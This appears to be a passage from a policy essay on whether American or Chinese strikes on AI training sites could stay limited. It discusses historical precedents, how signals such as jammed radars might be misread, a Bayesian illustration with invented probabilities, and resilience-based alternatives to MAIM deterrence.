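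An open attack on home territory can remain limited, at least for a while. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in an operation involving more than 125 aircraft. Iran replied by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving notice, and a ceasefire followed within a day. Eight months later, the United States and Israel began a larger war. The case is only a partial guide, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not strike the American mainland.

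The closest precedents for an attack on Chinese AI projects are from the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union explored attacking China's nuclear programme. In 1963 and 1964, before China's first nuclear test, American officials studied ways to destroy the programme. In 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked Chinese nuclear sites. Neither country attacked, although the sites were easier to identify than a dangerous training run would be. This is evidence against the expectation in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a superpower would not stay passive. However, a few early nuclear weapons threatened the superpowers less than a monopoly on superintelligence might.

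Suppose American missiles destroy one training site in inland China at 3 am. Washington may have debated for months how to keep the attack small, but Chinese leaders would know nothing about that debate. The table lists what they might learn in the first few hours and how well it fits three interpretations of the attack.

| What Chinese leaders learn | The target is one project | The target is China's AI industry | A war has begun |
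|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions at one training site and nowhere else | Fits well | Fits if more strikes are coming | Fits poorly, because the attacker has wasted its surprise on computers |
| Radars jammed or destroyed on the route to the site | Fits if the attacker needed a way in | Fits | Fits well |
| Power and telephone failures nearby | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Foreign code in the networks of other AI companies | Fits if it is left over from old espionage | Fits well | Fits |
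| American forces on higher alert in the Pacific | Fits, as a precaution against retaliation | Fits | Fits well |
| A call from Washington to say that the attack is over | Fits well | Fits only if the call is false | Fits only if the call is a trick |

Some of these signs would mislead Beijing even if Washington were sincere. After an attack, engineers across China would search their networks much harder and would probably find old intrusions that looked like part of a new campaign. American commanders would prepare for retaliation, and their preparations would resemble a second wave of attacks.

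A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much damage to the radars could matter. Suppose that when the explosions begin, before Chinese leaders know anything else, they see a 60% chance that the target is one project, a 25% chance that it is the whole industry and a 15% chance that a war is starting. They think the chance of seeing damage at one site and nowhere else would be 50% if the target were one project, 20% if it were the industry and 5% if it were war. If they see this, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the target is one project rises to 84% and the probability of war falls to 2%. They think the chance of seeing damage both at one site and to radars along the way would be 50%, 40% and 50% respectively. If they see this instead, the probability that the target is one project is 63% and the probability of war is 16%.

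In both cases they correctly judge that a limited attack is the most likely explanation. But a government that sees a 16% chance of general war with a nuclear power may well disperse its missiles and put its forces on alert. Washington would then have to interpret those steps.

The United States could reduce the danger by not attacking the radars, as India did on the first night of its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, and relying on stealthy aircraft or missiles. It could also call Beijing within minutes to name the site and explain why it had attacked. A routine channel for talks on AI would help. According to Stokes's report, Trump and Xi told their representatives to set one up after their meeting in Beijing in May 2026. But China might understand the limit and still retaliate because of where the attack took place, as Pakistan did in 2025.

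A Chinese attack on a training site in Texas would be even harder to recognise as limited. China has few conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland, though the Pentagon has said that China may be exploring intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. American satellites would detect such a launch almost at once but could not show what kind of warhead the missile carried, so for about half an hour the president would have to consider that it might be nuclear. Drones launched from a truck near the site would avoid that danger, but investigators would be unsure at first who had sent them, and operators of every large data centre in the country would have reason to fear that another truck was parked nearby.

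If the United States had first struck a Chinese training site, an attack on one American training site would be China's most obvious way to reply in kind. Washington could recognise such a reply more easily than it could have connected Iran's strikes on Amazon with a nuclear plant at Darkhovin. But a foreign attack on the American mainland would also put a president under heavy pressure to escalate.

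*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, would rely on resilience instead of threats of sabotage. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and argues that a more resilient AI industry would help to deter conflict and prevent disruption to American progress. A developer with copies of its models and spare chips elsewhere could lose one site without losing the race. Its government could then take days rather than hours to work out what an attack meant.

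Making AI projects resilient to attack conflicts with MAIM, under which they are meant to stay visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a race between opaque, heavily protected projects would invite panic. Resilience would make a single strike less useful, which may persuade a rival not to attack. But a rival determined to stop the project would have to hit many sites, and China or the United States could not be expected to see that as a limited attack.
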